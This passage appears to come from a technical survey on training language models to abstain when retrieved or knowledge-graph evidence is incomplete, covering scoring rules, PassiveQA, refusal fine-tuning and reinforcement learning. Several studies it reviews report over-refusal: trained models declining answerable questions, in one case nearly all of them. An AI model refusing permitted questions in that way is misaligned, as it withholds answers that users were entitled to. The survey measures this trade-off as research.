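| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |

The top row shows the right-or-wrong grading that encourages guessing. A developer can make a model more cautious by raising either the penalty for mistakes or the score for abstaining.

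Stating the scores in a prompt has some effect even without training. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 mini the scores in the third row and asked it to state its confidence and follow some principles of honesty. On questions about obscure facts, the model answered 56% instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. A model with accurate confidence estimates that followed the 0.70 rule would be wrong on at most 30% of its answers. Withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence did slightly better at the same coverage, with 32% wrong.

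The formula applies to each question separately, but a model can learn one policy for all of them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a test with a small model that got about 70% of school maths problems right. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and the penalty for a mistake varied. At a penalty of 2.34 points, answering every problem would score zero on average. With penalties below that level, the trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. With a penalty four times as high, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. The break-even confidence at that penalty is about 0.90, so the reward favoured answering those problems, but the model had not learned to tell easy problems from hard ones.

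### PassiveQA

The closest work to graph RAG is Baidya (2026), in *PassiveQA*, who trained a planner, a language model that chooses what a question-answering system should do next. The planner reads triples from a graph and picks one of three actions:

- **Answer** if the graph contains a complete path.
- **Ask** if the user could supply what is missing.
- **Abstain** if the topic is absent or no reply from the user would help.

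Abstaining is appropriate when the knowledge graph lacks the triple needed to answer. For a question such as "Am I eligible for the pension plan?", the system should instead ask for the user's years of service.

Baidya took questions from four existing sets, which covered dialogues about government rules, conversations about Wikipedia articles, HotpotQA, and clauses in confidentiality agreements. Baidya converted their original labels into the three actions. For example, the planner should abstain if a contract didn't mention a clause. A program extracted a graph from the same texts, and Baidya added 4,295 placeholder nodes for missing information. Each training example contained a question, up to 12 triples, lists of known and missing information, and a target reply with four reasoning steps and a decision. Baidya trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on 9,000 of these examples.

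On 5,218 test examples, the planner's F1 was 71.2% for answering, 63.4% for abstaining and 32.6% for asking. It abstained on 58.1% of the questions that called for it. The best untrained system abstained on 13.3% of such questions, but in a different test of 900 questions. The planner chose the right action for 78.4% of single questions and 25.6% of questions within a conversation. Baidya attributes the lower figure to a length limit that cut off earlier turns.

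These results provide little evidence about safety. According to the paper's abstract, the planner lowers the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 33.8%, but the detailed results show that both figures come from systems without the planner. Baidya doesn't report how many wrong answers resulted from the planner's decisions or how many answerable questions it left unanswered.

The inputs also partly revealed the labels. For every question labelled "answer", the list of missing information was empty. Baidya also removed the placeholders from these questions' triples and discarded any of these questions for which the graph had returned nothing. The same rules apparently applied to the test questions. A system in real use would have to determine for itself whether any information was missing.

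Some of the labels are doubtful. In one training example, the user asks how an album sold, and the target reply asks the user to specify the album's sales performance, which is what the user wanted to know. The planner should abstain here because the graph lacks the information. Many "ask" labels came from a flag in the Wikipedia conversations that invites a follow-up question, but the flag doesn't mean the original question lacked an answer. Labels like these may partly explain the low score for asking.

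In one failure especially relevant to incomplete graphs, the planner was asked for the GDP of Iceland and received two triples, which gave the country's location in the North Atlantic and its nickname. It chose to answer, and the model that writes the answers invented a figure. The planner correctly abstained when the graph returned nothing for a question about a contract. Baidya concludes that the planner had not learned to check whether the facts attached to an entity were the kind the question needed, and suggests training on questions where the entity is present but the needed facts are missing. This single example doesn't show how common the error was.

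The planner also made the opposite mistake. When asked whether a contract allowed someone to share confidential information with employees, it requested clarification even though the contract answered the question. The triples included a placeholder that had been added for a different question.

### Other training with graphs

In *To Answer or Not to Answer (TAONA)*, Yan, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) describe a system that must leave out information that the graph contains but someone has blocked, for example for safety reasons. The system infers which nodes are blocked. Because the evidence exists in these cases, the results can't show whether a model notices that evidence is missing.

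*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) tests models on questions about time, some of them unanswerable, with input from knowledge graphs. Models abstained less when given more graph input, which reduced wrong abstentions but risked reducing correct ones too. Supervised fine-tuning had a similar effect. Even models trained on refusals answered too many unanswerable questions, so adding refusals to the training data doesn't guarantee a more cautious model.

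### Refusal training with retrieved passages

At the 2026 AAAI conference, Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, reported a more controlled test. They first checked which factual questions Qwen2.5-7B could answer from memory, then trained several versions of it, including these:

- **Refusals without passages.** The model sees only the question and learns to refuse if it didn't know the answer.
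- **Refusals with irrelevant passages.** The labels are the same, but unhelpful passages accompany each question.
- **Mixed training.** This adds examples that include a supporting passage, for which the target is always the correct answer.

They tested each version with ten irrelevant passages, and again with nine irrelevant passages and one containing the answer. The percentages below are calculated from their published precision and refusal rates.

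| Training | Irrelevant only: correct | Wrong | Refused | One supporting: correct | Wrong | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.7 | 53.0 | 36.3 | 86.3 | 13.7 | 0 |
| Refusals without passages | 8.3 | 20.0 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| Refusals with irrelevant passages | 33.3 | 24.3 | 42.3 | 64.3 | 12.7 | 23.0 |
| Mixed | 41.0 | 53.0 | 6.0 | 82.7 | 17.3 | 0 |

Training with irrelevant passages cut wrong answers by more than half and tripled correct answers from memory when the test passages were also irrelevant. But when a passage contained the answer, the same model refused 23% of the questions. Per 100 questions, it gave 22 fewer correct answers and only one fewer wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues explain that models trained to refuse tended to decline questions they couldn't answer from memory, even when the passage contained the answer.

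Mixed training removed nearly all of that over-abstention. It also removed most of the benefit, since the model gave as many wrong answers as the untrained model when the passages were irrelevant.

The study counts a remembered answer as correct. But for a system that must answer only from its evidence, every answer in the irrelevant-only test would be a mistake. By that standard, the untrained model failed on 64% of the questions and the version trained with irrelevant passages failed on 58%. The training therefore made the model's guesses more accurate but only slightly reduced how often it answered without evidence.

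*DeclineCraft* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for Trust-Align, a pair of models fine-tuned to abstain when the retrieved documents don't state the answer. Training raised correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3% for the smaller model and from 57.0% to 89.7% for the larger one. But the trained models attempted only about 43% of answerable questions, while every other system in the comparison attempted at least 78.7%. *DeclineCraft* counts some questions as answerable because the model knows the answer, so part of this apparent over-abstention is what the Trust-Align models were trained to do.

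### Reinforcement learning and its costs

Ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers tends to make abstention worse, according to *AbstentionBench* (2025). Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tried to correct this with rewards for both kinds of question. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 examples, then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of which lacked necessary information. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, the rewards were:

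| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | None possible | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains what is missing |

This scheme charges for wrong refusals and charges nothing for wrong answers, so the break-even formula above doesn't apply. Suppose a model thinks a question is unanswerable with probability *u*, and would answer correctly with probability *p* if it is answerable. Assuming that it can explain what is missing, abstaining pays when:

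$$u-(1-u)>(1-u)\,p\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u>\frac{1+p}{2+p}$$

If *p* is 0.5, the model should abstain only when *u* is above 0.6. If it is sure that the question has an answer, it should guess even when it has no idea what the answer is. The reward therefore teaches a model to recognise incomplete questions, but not to abstain when it simply doesn't know the answer.

These are the results on a test set that Liang and colleagues built from several existing benchmarks:

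| Version | Refused unanswerable | Refused answerable | Correct on answerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Untrained, with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| No penalty for wrong refusals | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| No unanswerable training questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

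The full method greatly increased correct refusals and barely changed the rate of wrong ones. Putting five examples in a prompt achieved most of the same increase with almost no downside. Comparing the full method with the untrained model understates how much accuracy it loses on answerable questions, because similar training without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% on them, about 10 points higher than the full method. Without the penalty for wrong refusals, the model refused more than a third of the answerable questions.

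The gains shrank on some unfamiliar questions. On Abstain-QA, a separate benchmark, correct refusals rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%. When *DeclineCraft* tested the trained model with retrieved documents, which its training had not included, the model scored 44.9%, below the starting model's 49.1%.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used a reward that penalizes mistakes. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is *p* − τ, so the model should answer when its confidence is above τ. They trained Qwen3-14B this way on trivia questions, with no retrieved evidence. They also trained a selector, a separate scorer that estimates how likely a proposed answer is to be right and withholds it if the estimate is too low.

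The table shows results per 100 questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The filter withholds answers based on the original model's estimate of whether they are correct. The reinforcement-learning row shows the best-scoring variant.

| Method | TriviaQA: correct | Wrong | NQ-Open: correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt that states the threshold | 45 | 34 | 15 | 42 |
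| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter | 16 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Trained selector | 26 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Compared with the prompt, reinforcement learning avoided 28 wrong answers on TriviaQA but lost 23 correct ones. The selector avoided slightly more wrong answers and lost fewer correct ones. On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions that neither method had trained on, only 57% of the selector's answers were right. That is below both thresholds, so the selector would have scored better by declining every question. The differences between the reinforcement learning variants were too uncertain to show which worked best, and each variant had trained on only 504 questions.

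Terven and colleagues point out one reason why a penalty may fail to teach abstention. As explained earlier, such training compares several attempts at the same question. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if attempt *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *c̄* be the average for the others. If every attempt is an answer, the comparison is:

$$(c_i-\tau)-(\bar c-\tau)=c_i-\bar c$$

If a model never abstains during training, the penalty τ for wrong answers cancels out, and the training signal is the same whether τ is large or zero. The penalty can favor abstaining over answering wrongly only if at least one attempt is an abstention, which is a good reason to fine-tune the model on some refusals first.

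### Choosing the unanswerable examples

The simplest way to create an unanswerable example is to delete all the evidence. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what is lost by training on such examples. They left the language models unchanged and trained a readout, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether a passage answers the question. They trained one version on unanswerable questions with their original, related passages and another on the same questions with the passages removed. They then adjusted both versions' probabilities using the same realistic examples.

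The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 come with passages on the right topic. Keeping the passages raised AUC on this dataset from 0.923 to 0.947 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.904 to 0.934 for Gemma-2-9B. The average error rate over answerable and unanswerable questions fell from 13.6% to 11.2% for Qwen and from 17.7% to 13.3% for Gemma. A better threshold couldn't have closed the gap in AUC, because moving a threshold doesn't change the ranking of the questions.

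Zhang and colleagues then used the readouts to withhold the models' answers, choosing thresholds that maximised F1. Training with passages raised F1 by 4.0 points for Qwen and 1.9 for Gemma. These versions kept more correct answers but also let through more answers to unanswerable questions, so they were not safer at those thresholds. For Qwen, the better readout was not clearly better than withholding nothing (82.7 against 81.5).

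The advantage also disappeared or reversed with some other classifiers and model layers. On a second question set, a classifier that only counted words was more accurate than either readout, so a high score there may not reflect any reading of the passage. Results on SQuAD 2.0 are stronger evidence because simple text classifiers did little better than chance on it.

Easy examples can mislead both developers and models. The readouts looked nearly perfect on validation questions with no passages, which would have given a developer little warning of their errors on realistic questions. *Reinforcement Learning for Grounded Response and Abstention under Contextual Evidence* (2026) warns that a model can learn superficial patterns instead of checking the evidence if sufficient and insufficient examples are too easy to tell apart. Its training method, also called GRACE but unrelated to the benchmark,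 therefore removes the supporting text from retrieved material and varies how difficult the remainder is.

### Training on partial evidence

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, trained on nearly complete evidence directly. For each of 2,400 multi-hop questions, they prepared four texts:

1. unrelated or weakly related material;
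2. part of the support, with a necessary fact missing;
3. just enough to answer;
4. enough to answer, plus extra material.

The target is to abstain on the first two and answer on the last two. For text *k*, let *s*ₖ be the log-probability of starting the correct answer minus that of abstaining. One part of the training minimises:

$$\max(0,\;s_2+m)+\max(0,\;m-s_3)$$

This is zero only if the model prefers abstaining by at least a margin *m* when one fact is missing, and prefers answering by at least *m* once that fact is added. For the Paris question, adding (France, currency, euro) would have to switch the model's preference from abstaining to answering.

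Sato and colleagues compared this method with others on Qwen2.5-3B. The unanswerable test questions were new, but came from the same three question sets.

| Training | Answered unanswerable questions without support | Abstained on answerable questions | F1 on answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient texts only | 77.8% | 0% | 66.0 |
| All four texts, "sure" or "unsure" labels | 16.3% | 24.7% | 54.4 |
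| All four texts, special rejection token | 10.1% | 23.6% | 59.0 |
| All four texts, with the margin above | 9.5% | 23.4% | 58.4 |

Most of the improvement came from including insufficient texts in training, since adding the margin was barely better than using the rejection token. The model also abstained on nearly a quarter of answerable questions. F1 fell by only about 7 to 12 points because many of the withheld answers would have been poor anyway. The results come from one training run of a small model, and automatic checks were used to determine which answers had support.

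The method did worst on questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it answered 18.0% of the unanswerable ones. Sato and colleagues attribute this to texts that mention the right entities but lack the fact linking them. A knowledge graph with one triple missing from the path likewise contains the entities but not the link between them.

### From irrelevant evidence to a nearly complete path

A model that learns to refuse when the evidence is irrelevant may still answer when the graph is missing one triple. Suppose a model trains only on the first and third examples in the table at the start of this section, the complete path and the fact about the Amazon. It can get both right by answering if the evidence mentions Paris and refusing otherwise. When (France, currency, euro) is missing, the evidence still mentions Paris, France and a currency, the French franc. A model following this rule would therefore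 answer, and it could choose "French franc".

This is an inference, because no published experiment seems to train one model on irrelevant evidence alone and another on nearly complete evidence, then test both on graphs with broken paths. The mistake about Iceland's GDP fits it, but that is a single case. Zhou and colleagues show that refusals learned with irrelevant passages transfer badly to sufficient ones, but their questions needed only one passage, so no evidence could be nearly complete. Sato and colleagues always trained on irrelevant and partial texts together and report a single abstention rate for both, 93.4%, so it is unclear whether the partial texts were harder.

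Deleting single triples would produce more suitable training examples, but it would cause the same problems in training as it does in tests. A model may learn to detect traces of the deletion or, as RetinaQA seems partly to have done, learn which particular elements are missing. If the graph still contains another path to the answer, the label "insufficient information" would train the model to refuse an answerable question.
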